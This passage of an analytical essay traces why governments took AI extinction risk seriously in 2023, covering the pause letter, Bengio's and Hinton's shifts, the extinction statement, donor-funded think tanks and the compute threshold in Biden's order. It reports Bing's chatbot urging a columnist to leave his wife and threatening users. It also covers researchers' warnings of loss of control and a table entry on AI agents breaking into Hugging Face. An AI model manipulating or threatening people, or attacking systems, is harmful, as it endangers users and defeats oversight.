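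Labour had promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but no such law has passed. By September 2024, AEI's *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* (2024) already described a move from safety leadership towards wider use of AI at home. After Andy Burnham appointed a minister for AI, Leca wrote for the public-affairs firm College Green Group that the UK still relied on existing laws and specialist regulators, much as the white paper had proposed in March 2023.

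## Researchers' warnings and the extinction-risk statement

British ministers began to talk about extinction only after well-known researchers had done so, so ChatGPT's role depends partly on what prompted the researchers' warnings. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed them, the warnings were mainly a way that OpenAI's releases affected governments. Otherwise, the warnings were at least partly a separate cause, and some might have come in 2023 even without those releases.

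### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter, dated 22 March, asked for a pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reports that the signatories complained of an "out-of-control race" in "recent months" to build digital minds that nobody could understand or reliably control. They also asked whether society should "risk loss of control of our civilization" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*).

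Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, says he signed the letter on 29 March. The New York Times ran its article about it the same day, so few people may have known of the letter in its first week. Britain's white paper also came out that day, so the letter is even less likely to have influenced it.

At a press conference, Bengio and two representatives of the Future of Life Institute said they wanted to give companies, governments and the public time to understand the technology and write rules for it, and did not want to end AI research, BetaKit reported. Bengio explained his own reasons in a blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He feared what people might do with GPT-4 and its successors, though he did not think GPT-4 would turn on humanity by itself. He also thought ChatGPT had given the less cautious companies an advantage.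 He probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but this "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion.

More than 1,000 people signed the call for a pause, but few of them worked at the leading laboratories, and no pause followed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did not sign, although he thought it far from absurd to treat AI with extreme caution. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he wrote that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to change his mind.

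The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter depended heavily on two OpenAI releases. It called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and ChatGPT had started much of the race it criticized. Without those releases, the institute could still have written a different letter, as it had in the past, but probably not this one at that time.

### What changed Bengio's mind

Bengio has described his change of mind in detail in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed. He realised, to his surprise, that the best systems had more or less mastered language and could essentially pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that people take it for a human.

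GPT-4 then showed obvious progress on deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. He suspected that OpenAI had achieved this through more computing power and longer training or better data, without any new principle. He had also spent two years on his own method, which might close the remaining gap. He had believed that human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

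TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* calls his first reaction to ChatGPT "visceral", which doesn't fit very well with the other account, in which he was looking for bugs. But in both accounts, his views shifted gradually over the winter and spring.

Years before ChatGPT, Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which Stuart Russell warned that people might lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but thought it would matter only in the distant future, and he continued to feel good about his work. The same argument moved him only after he had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, which suggests that seeing these systems made the difference. However, Bengio wrote this account after the events, and he warns that his own thinking is probably biased too.

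By Bengio's account, ChatGPT began to change his mind before GPT-4 was released, and GPT-4 strengthened the effect. It is less clear whether a public release was needed to change his mind. OpenAI had used almost the same training method for InstructGPT months earlier, and Bengio does not mention reacting to it.

### What changed Hinton's mind

Hinton gave a different explanation in *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), when asked at the start of May what had changed. He said he had been "shocked" that PaLM, a large language model at Google, could explain why a joke was funny. He concluded that such systems might be "a much better form of intelligence" than ours. Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, almost eight months before ChatGPT's launch, without releasing it to the public.

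He also had a theoretical reason. In an interview excerpted by nbaradar, in *Geoffrey Hinton*, he put his change of mind down to his research at Google, where he was trying to design analog language models that would use much less power. The work made him appreciate the advantage of being digital, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A digital model's knowledge is in its weights (its parameters), which a computer can copy exactly.
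2. Thousands of computers can therefore run the same model, and each copy can learn from different data.
3. The copies can share what they learn by exchanging weights, so each soon knows what all the others have learned.
4. Brains can't do this. One person has to explain things to another, slowly, in words.

Bengio, who learned the argument from a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May, puts the speed of human speech at 39 bits a second. At that speed, a person would need about 1,300 years to pass on the 1.6 trillion bits in a model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each. Hinton himself used the example of a doctor who had seen 100 million patients. He told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better.

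ChatGPT may have added to his worry. A New Yorker profile quoted by Ingram says that he grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT, and that he tried a pun about Fox News on it. But he made up the pun after Fox had asked him for an interview about AI, so he may already have been a public critic by then.

Hinton rarely singled out GPT-4 as the cause of his change of mind. On the day the news of his departure broke, he told Lazarus that he had been unable to sleep for months. GPT-4 had been out for less than seven weeks, so his worry may have begun before its release. But he told another interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views, according to Fortune (2023), which suggests that the change had happened within the past year. It remains unclear when he changed his mind.

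Hinton called his reasons for leaving Google "complicated". At 75 he found the technical work harder. He wanted to praise Google's conduct and thought people would believe him more readily if he no longer worked there. He also wanted to stop censoring himself. He thought Google had responsibly held back its chatbots until Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, left it no choice.

News outlets may have overstated Hinton's and Bengio's remorse. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton had told the New York Times he regretted his life's work, but he told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets." A BBC headline said Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but Bengio says he never said that.

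Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached much the same conclusion "without talking to each other". Bengio's warning was mostly a result of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Hinton could well have reached his view without either, from PaLM, a model inside Google, and his own research. His warning still depended on the general progress in language models, which included PaLM. The press also introduced him as a pioneer of the technology behind ChatGPT, which gave readers a reason to care what he thought.

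### The one-sentence statement

The idea for the Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May came from David Krueger, who later joined Britain's taskforce. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. In 2023 he proposed a one-sentence statement, which more people could agree on than a long letter.

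The 22-word statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should have the same priority worldwide as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the organisers first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. The statement then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. The centre checked each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

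Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He wanted to unite experts who disagreed about which dangers mattered and what to do about them. The preamble to the centre's *Statement on AI Risk* gives another aim, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. Common knowledge requires people to know that others share their opinion. A researcher who worries in private and thinks he is almost alone has good reason to keep quiet. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private.

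More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, and the number of prominent signatories later passed 500, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. Hinton and Bengio headed the list, followed closely by the chief executives Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, but no leader of Meta signed. Scientists from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed, as did Bill Gates, the climate writer Bill McKibben and Aaronson, who had not supported a pause. Representative Ted Lieu, who in January had introduced the resolution written by ChatGPT, also signed.

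DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the brief statement did not explain what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do it. The signatories also had different risks in mind. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, but two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that the danger lay in AI's direct effects on the physical world and in flaws that could compromise every copy of a system at once. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

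The statement therefore showed governments how worried experts were, but it contained no policy advice. This may be why it spread further than the pause letter, which proposed a specific measure that the company heads did not want.

One sign of the statement's effect was a change in tone at White House briefings. Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, wrote in April that the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that everyone on Earth would die. When the question came up again after the statement, "no one laughed", according to the newsletter *AI #14*. Jean-Pierre said that the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities. But the heads of the same companies had met President Biden in the meantime, and Hinton had left Google, so the change can't be attributed to the statement alone.

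Krueger does not credit ChatGPT. He called 2023 a "watershed moment" but told the Canadian committee that ChatGPT's release, which he misdated to 2023, had unfortunately helped AI companies to become powerful and harder to regulate. ChatGPT may have had little to do with the idea for the statement, but it probably had more influence on who signed, since Bengio was near the top of the list and the organisers used famous names to attract others. *Doom Inc* (Brownell, 2023) reports that in late May a retired researcher in Mexico received an email from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". It was almost certainly an invitation to sign.

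### Ngo's rule

Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI, suggested as a rule of thumb that people take AI risk seriously in proportion to how seriously they take artificial general intelligence (AGI). Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to study what it might do. Ngo cited Hinton and Bengio as examples, and Russell and some "accelerationists", who want AI to develop faster, as exceptions. He concluded that the wave of interest in regulation had not been feasible until after ChatGPT.

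Five well-documented cases give a rough test:

| Researcher | View of human-level AI | Concern about extinction | Fits the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger | In 2012, moved from about a century away to a couple of decades | Began to worry at once | Yes |
| Bengio | In 2023, moved from decades or centuries away to 5–20 years | Rose over the same months | Yes |
| Hinton | Came to think it might be 5–20 years away, and superior to the brain | Rose from almost none | Yes |
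| Russell | Warned of it for years before ChatGPT | High throughout | No, according to Ngo |
| Yann LeCun | Revised his estimate, according to Bengio | Remained low | No |

Hinton's history supports Ngo's rule more strongly than his 2023 interviews suggest. According to Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over*, in 2017 he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the standard method of training neural networks, and thought the field needed a new path. By 2023, models trained by back-propagation had convinced him that machines would overtake people. His fear of the technology grew along with his respect for it.

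Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told the Senate that he, Hinton and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, had all revised their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. Yet LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, dismissed the danger in a debate with Bengio: "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." *Can Humanity Survive AI* pairs this remark with his agreement that human-level AI is coming. Russell's question of how to keep power over more capable machines is worth asking however far off they are.

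Most people therefore seem to need to believe that AGI is near before they worry, but that belief alone doesn't seem to be enough to worry them. Paul Christiano's recent case fits this pattern. Christiano, who co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". Five or six famous cases chosen in hindsight can't show that the pattern holds generally.

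Ngo's application of the rule to ChatGPT is weaker than the rule itself, because ChatGPT was only one of the things that could convince people to take AGI seriously. Hinton's online course and an advance in image recognition convinced Krueger, and PaLM helped convince Hinton. Politicians, however, were unlikely to take Hinton's course or see a model inside Google, so a free chatbot was a much more likely introduction for them.

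### Warnings before 2022

The main arguments predated 2023. Alan Turing warned that machines might one day take control, and researchers began more rigorous work on the problem in the 2000s, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence*, which the press covered widely, that AI might become far more intelligent than people and then wipe them out.

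Most AI researchers were annoyed. Krueger, then a student in Bengio's group, describes the reaction in *Diary of a Doomer*. Bengio thought such fears came from reading too much science fiction, and played them down on Canadian radio. He also argued that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. When Krueger defended the "alarmists" on the group's mailing list, he set off a discussion of 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. Russell began warning publicly of the danger at about the same time but got less attention than Bostrom.

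Governments responded even less. American strategy documents hardly mentioned Hawking's and Musk's warnings, and in 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines a distraction from more mundane risks.

Fame alone doesn't explain the difference. In 2019 *Nature* published an interview in which Bengio warned that the "dangers of abuse" of AI were "very real", according to Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019). He gave the interview in January and had won the Turing Award by the time it appeared. No hearings on extinction followed, but he was not talking about extinction, so Russell's book is a better comparison. It made the same argument as in 2023, and its author had co-written the standard AI textbook, but it had no comparable effect on governments.

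By 2023, models were more capable, famous researchers had become worried, company heads were willing to sign a warning, and the audience had used a chatbot. The earlier warnings suggest that arguments and a distinguished author were not enough to get governments' attention, but they can't show which of these changes mattered most. It would help to know how governments would have responded to the same warning from Hinton in 2021, when he did not yet believe it.

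### Company interests and distraction

Critics suspected the companies' motives as soon as the statement appeared. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. Warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which could attract investors, and strict rules might keep out smaller competitors. Altman had given critics more reason for suspicion by threatening to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned rules, though he soon withdrew the threat.

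Executives may well have endorsed the warnings out of self-interest, but that explains the researchers' support poorly. Krueger started the statement after a decade in which talking about extinction risk could damage a career, and Bengio had stayed at a university throughout. Hinton had left his job at Google, although partly so that he could praise the company. Bengio did agree with part of the critics' case, since he suspected that many people in AI companies hoped regulation would level the playing field.

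Other critics objected that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* listed biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and resource use. The researcher Timnit Gebru criticised the focus on AI's agency, especially when it came from people who had invested billions in AI companies. In October, four months after signing the extinction-risk statement, Schneier (2023) complained in *AI Risks* that people who feared extinction had "steamrollered" the public conversation.

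The signatories replied that governments could do both. Hendrycks listed bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent risks and said societies could manage several at once, "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" When Bengio signed the pause letter, he wrote that harms to people alive today were more tangible and should not be put aside. He wanted to weigh every risk by its size and probability.

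Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more than catastrophe did.

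The experiments are fairly good evidence against the claim about public opinion, but they don't address a narrower objection about people whose time is limited. A person can worry about two things at once, but a minister who devotes a summit to frontier AI can't also devote it to discrimination, and newspapers have limited space on the front page. In Britain, critics such as Aitken had some grounds for complaint, because the government did restrict the Bletchley summit to frontier AI. They had fewer in the United States, where most senators kept asking about jobs, privacy and elections even when witnesses were talking about the loss of control.

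## Advocacy groups and their funders

Non-profits published the pause letter and the extinction statement, but most of the organised work on AI risk in Washington was less visible. Think tanks wrote papers, their staff testified to Congress or took jobs in government, and a few rich donors paid for much of it. Critics on the left and the right have since argued that these think tanks and donors steered American AI policy in 2023.

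### Donors, fellows and think tanks

The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped the groups concerned with existential risk, also names Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT came out. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that, by her count, these donors have given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI. That total covers research as well as advocacy and probably includes grants made after 2023, so it is a poor measure of what they spent on persuading governments that year.

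Open Philanthropy provided the first $2.9 million for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon places AI specialists in government offices and think tanks. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave $16 million to RAND, a research organisation that has worked for the American government for 75 years, to study the potential risks of advanced AI.

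In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), who summarised the report for Fortune, called this covert influence. Although a dozen people is not many in a Congress of 535 members, one adviser can matter a good deal in an office where nobody else knows the subject, and some senators were still asking in June how AI learns. The count dates from almost a year after ChatGPT's launch, so the network may have been smaller when the surge began.

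The same few people have often worked both in government and at the organisations that advise it. Jason Matheny co-chaired the task force that wrote the government's AI research plan in 2016, then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He later worked in the Biden White House and became head of RAND. He also sat on Horizon's board and on a five-member trust that oversees Anthropic. His RAND colleague Jeff Alstott had previously worked on technology at the White House and in the intelligence community. Both men had recently been officials, so they did not need a fellowship programme to reach people in government.

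Matheny testified before senators on 8 March 2023, six days before GPT-4's release, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-25* (2023). The other two witnesses were Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, formerly of the White House science office. So the advocates of 2023 did not all worry about the same dangers, and those who cared about discrimination and privacy also had access to Congress.

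### Ready proposals

An official who decides in May to act on AI and must produce a text by October has little time to invent a policy. Years of advocacy could therefore matter even if advocates did nothing to cause the surge. In Kingdon's terms, specialists keep proposals ready until a policy window opens, much as supporters of federal aid to schools did before Sputnik.

Working out how to regulate AI by computing power takes time. A developer can estimate in advance how many operations training a model will take. Training also needs thousands of advanced chips in one place, so it is hard to hide and only a few companies can do it. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) told senators that the government needed to see the hardware, training and release stages. He prioritized the early stages because nobody can take back a whole model once a company publishes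 it online.

Governments did not always adopt the proposals that were ready for them. Britain's white paper only suggested monitoring computing power, and neither Congress nor the White House created the licensing scheme that Altman and several senators wanted. The proposals that governments did adopt were for companies to report what they were doing.

The advocates were less prepared than their funding might suggest. Before ChatGPT, some people in the effective altruism movement had complained that their colleagues were seeking influential jobs without knowing what they would recommend. Others had thought governments would never act in time, and had put little effort into policy.

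### Tracing the compute threshold

On 19 September 2023, Alstott suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to a Senate subcommittee, six weeks before President Biden signed the executive order, which used the same threshold. He said it was several times larger than the training run of any existing system. The other witnesses came from CSET and another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023).

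Alstott made six recommendations. Five of them can be set beside the order:

| Subject | Alstott's recommendation | The executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing clusters | Owners report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large runs | Owners report them, with rules to follow on foreign customers of cloud services |
| Theft of models | Developers must keep models above 10²⁶ operations secure | Developers must report how they protect such models |
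| Dangerous abilities | Independent assessment before, during and after training, with power to hold a model back | Developers report the results of their own tests |
| Customers for synthetic DNA | Suppliers and makers of synthesis machines must know who they are | A screening system, binding on researchers with federal money |
| Dangerous DNA sequences | Suppliers must screen anything longer than, say, 50 base pairs | The same screening system |

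His other recommendation was a safe harbour in which companies and the government could tell each other about safety problems. The order's reporting rules contain nothing like it.

The order closely resembled Alstott's proposals in subject but was much weaker. Alstott compared his independent assessments to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, which can stop a launch, whereas the order gave nobody the power to stop a model. His example of a limit for clusters was 10,000 advanced chips, but the order set the limit at 10²⁰ operations a second, which in 2023 would have taken roughly 100,000 of the best chips at the precision commonly used for training.

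Senator Ted Cruz, who had chaired the first congressional hearing on AI in 2016, wrote to Matheny about the order in September 2024. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he claimed that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations, which is an overstatement. His other evidence is more serious. Citing Politico, he wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the order days before Biden signed it, and that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the rules on reporting and biology. A RAND spokesperson described this work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was a hostile source, but he and RAND agree that its staff contributed to the order and disagree only about how much.

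The testimony can't show who influenced whom. If RAND was already helping with the order in September, Alstott may have been telling the Senate what was already in a draft. He also may not have chosen the number. Altman had suggested a threshold of this kind in May, though he didn't name a figure in public.

The order's lower limit for models trained on biological data is harder to trace, because Alstott's testimony did not propose one. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that biosecurity was one of the few subjects on which the wide-ranging order was specific. RAND researchers were then studying whether language models would help someone make a biological weapon, and Alstott had warned that a single person might one day cause a pandemic. The lower limit could plausibly have come from RAND's drafts, Amodei's July testimony to the Senate, or the government's own biologists.

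Still, it would be a strange coincidence if officials and RAND had arrived at 10²⁶ separately. People funded by Open Philanthropy very probably had considerable influence on the order's provisions on the most capable models.

### The charge of capture

Politico's reports in the autumn of 2023 suggested something like regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, so its fellows might favour rules that suited those companies, or prioritise distant risks over present ones.

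Cruz made the argument from the right in 2024, when he wrote to several agencies about their use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets them borrow staff from universities and non-profits. He claimed that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside" through these staff. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quotes the letters and criticizes the network, but cautions that Matheny and the White House adviser Ben Buchanan may have had ties to CSET without taking their opinions from it or its donors.

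Some of Cruz's case does not hold up. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of the AI companies, though its money came from Moskovitz. His figures for its grants and his evidence about the fellows came partly from web pages that Open Philanthropy and Horizon had published themselves, which weakens the charge of secrecy. The public did, however, learn of RAND's drafting from reporters. The threshold is also poorly designed for keeping out small competitors. No existing model had reached it, and only the richest companies were likely to do so soon, so a small company would have had nothing to report.

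The AI Now Institute, a critic from the left, argues instead that talk of existential risk in 2023 often overshadowed the harms that companies were already causing. It says this talk also drew governments closer to the industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and relied on the companies' expertise. Scale AI and Anthropic, for example, helped the British and American safety institutes develop their tests. AI Now also notes that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and that fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against a modest safety rule.

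AI Now is right about the reliance on companies, which was visible as early as the July commitments. Its claim that other issues were displaced is less convincing, at least in the United States. AI Now itself calls Biden's order a bright spot because of the rules on how the government bought and used AI. Congress passed no general AI law that year, so legislation on extinction can hardly have displaced legislation on discrimination. And during the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London about people already harmed by faulty and discriminatory systems, and said that such threats, too, could "feel existential".

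AI Now's own account of a later fight in California is also evidence that safety groups were not simply a front for the AI companies. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on the developers of the largest models. Safety groups campaigned for it, while much of the industry opposed it "with all their might" and Anthropic gave it only hesitant support. The governor vetoed it.

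### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, revived and broadened the charge. He used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with "propaganda money". As evidence he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

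A gap between two countries' poll results can have many causes, including how freely people answer. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers these billionaires talk about. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried more about present harms even after reading about catastrophe, which supports his view. Funding for warnings about extinction is unlikely to explain why people fear losing their jobs.

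Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and growth but posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. This answers the accusation of gloom but not that of influence. Weiss-Blatt's claim that the movement is "top down" fairly describes its funding. Adelstein replied that her map shows hundreds of separate groups using similar language, but not necessarily coordinating.

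The Trump administration's next actions are more useful evidence than the argument. In May 2026 Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* (2026) noted that officials who had mocked Biden's safety efforts were about to copy several of them. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Sacks, who had left his post by then, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, lobbied Trump not to sign the order. Trump signed a version of it eleven days after Kahn's article. His administration owed Open Philanthropy nothing but still came to support early government access to the most capable models, so support for that policy did not depend on having the network's people in office. Those people may still have made the policy easier to adopt, because by 2026 the government had an institute that knew how to test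 models. The Commerce Department had set up the institute to support the department's duties under Biden's order, which RAND's staff had helped to write.

### Advocates on their own influence

Haydn Belfield doubted that Britain's existential-risk think tanks had become any better at petitioning the government. If he was right, the government had become more receptive in 2023. Belfield had some reason to play down their influence, as the press was then describing his colleagues as the power behind Sunak. His point also fits Washington less well, where the network had new money in 2023. But RAND's grant came in the year of the surge and may have been a response to it, and the movement had just lost Bankman-Fried, one of its biggest benefactors. A sudden increase in funding therefore does not seem to explain the timing well.

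Matthew Barnett reached a similar conclusion soon after the executive order, in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. He thought the events of 2023 had refuted a common assumption among effective altruists that governments would ignore AI until it was too late. The timing of these events, he wrote, "strongly suggests" that progress in language models had prompted them, "rather than any special push" by the movement. He advised its members to worry less about whether regulation would happen and more about its quality. One weakness in his argument is that his list of events includes the pause letter and the extinction statement. Advocacy groups organised both, so he counted part of the push as part of the response. The groups may have brought some governments' reactions forward by weeks or months, as the British case suggests, even if they could not have produced them in 2021.

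*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) opens by saying that ChatGPT's launch caught the world off guard and started the global conversation about AI. Markus Anderljung's organisation, GovAI, had promoted rules for frontier AI, so he could have claimed more of the credit. The statement is limited evidence, however, because it comes from a conventional introduction to an article.

Richard Ngo criticised Washington's advocates for reacting too slowly to ChatGPT. He thought they had been too cautious about widening the range of respectable opinion, and wanted someone with solid Washington credentials to say openly that AI might take over. When asked about the pause letter that spring, for example, Matheny told senators that a verifiable international pause would be "very difficult" to arrange, according to Defense Daily. By September Alstott was warning of pandemics that could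 kill millions, but even he said much more about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control. The public alarm that spring came mainly from scientists and open letters, and the Washington network supplied detail once politicians were interested.

It is hard to say how much the network added to the scale of the response. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* doubts that the reports and meetings have made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely, and suggests that they helped provoke a well-funded opposition. Ngo, by contrast, thought people underestimated the work done in Washington because those who contributed to successes such as the executive order could not talk about it.

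RAND's drafting shows that he was right at least once. But claims of influence that leaves no trace are hard to check, and both advocates seeking grants and senators alleging a plot have reason to make them. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in the order in detail by 27 September 2024. Dated copies of RAND's drafts would show whether the White House had already chosen the policy when it asked for help, or chose it because RAND had one ready.

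## Comparison with other AI releases and incidents

Advocacy groups were already active in 2021, but governments paid them little attention. Comparing ChatGPT with AI systems that shared only some of its features can help show what had changed by 2023. For example, if governments ignored a similarly capable model that few people had heard of, then capability alone was not enough to get their attention.

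The table's last column lists official action in the six months after each event, or up to early December 2026 for the break-in at Hugging Face. The entries on ability and harm are rough judgements.

| Case | Who could use it | Gain in ability | Visible harm | Expert warnings | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June 2020 | Developers on a waiting list | Large | Little | Some, on misuse and bias | Nothing notable |
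| Claim that LaMDA was sentient, June 2022 | Google staff | None shown | None | One engineer, whom most experts contradicted | Nothing notable |
| Image generators, April–August 2022 | Millions by autumn | Large | Fake pornography, artists' complaints | Some, on misuse | A letter from a member of Congress |
| GPT-3.5 models for developers, 2022 | Anyone with a developer account | Moderate | Little | Few | Nothing notable |
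| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anyone, free | Small | Cheating, false answers | Few until March, then many | Temporary ban in Italy, Senate hearing, leaders' meetings with company heads |
| Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | People on a waiting list | Large | Hostile replies | Some | Nothing clearly separate from ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Anyone, free | Close to the best American models | Exposed user data | Some, on data and security | Bans and restrictions in several countries |
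| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 40 to 50 organisations | Large, in finding software flaws | No known attack | Its developer, then financial regulators | Emergency meetings, a US executive order |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nobody outside OpenAI | Agents able to attack a real company | Intrusion, five datasets accessed | Several safety researchers | Senate and FTC inquiries, a White House accord, a lawsuit by California |

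### Before ChatGPT

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of OpenAI's previous language model and could write passable articles after seeing a few examples. OpenAI's researchers warned that people might use it for spam, phishing and disinformation. But until November 2021 would-be users had to join a waiting list, and it was a tool for programmers. GPT-3 also came out a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had little time for other issues.

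Google's LaMDA got the press attention that GPT-3.5 lacked. In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the chatbot was sentient. Newspapers in many countries repeated the claim, but outsiders couldn't test it and most experts rejected it. Governments ignored the story, so a few weeks of headlines about a new chatbot were not enough to get their attention. The comparison with ChatGPT is weak, though, because a claim that a chatbot is sentient gives legislatures little to regulate.

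Image generators suggest that popular use and visible harm were not enough to draw the level of government attention that ChatGPT later received. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and opened it to everyone in September, when it already had more than 1.5 million users. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as a free download in August, and people soon used it to make violent and pornographic pictures. In September, Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to the White House's national security and science advisers, asking them to deal with the release of unsafe models and naming Stable Diffusion. No hearings followed that autumn, although the generators may have prepared officials for ChatGPT.

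China adopted rules on synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's launch. It had published a draft that January, before either generator came out, so neither can have prompted the rules.

The closest comparison with ChatGPT is the rest of the GPT-3.5 series. During 2022, anyone with a developer account could try these models on OpenAI's test page. AI safety researchers used them, but most people had never heard of them, and governments showed no sign of interest. The models differed little from ChatGPT in ability but much more in price, format and ease of use, which is good evidence that those three factors mattered.

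This comparison is flawed because the GPT-3.5 model most like ChatGPT came out only two days before it and had no time to become famous by itself. Free access was not enough to make a chatbot famous either. Meta put a free chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on the web for Americans in August 2022, and it attracted some mockery and then little interest, probably because it was much worse at conversation than ChatGPT. Before 2023, no other model had combined ChatGPT's quality with such easy access.

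### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, and more than a million people joined the waiting list within two days. The chatbot, codenamed Sydney, told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It sent threatening messages to other users, perhaps because it had received less RLHF than ChatGPT. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges.

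Bing's effect on governments is hard to isolate because it came ten weeks after ChatGPT, and everything governments did in the next six months could equally be a response to ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the pause letter. Otherwise it ought to be the most informative case, since it combined a large gain in ability, many users and alarming behaviour. Its clearest political effect was on Gary Marcus, who turned to policy because of it and testified to the Senate in May.

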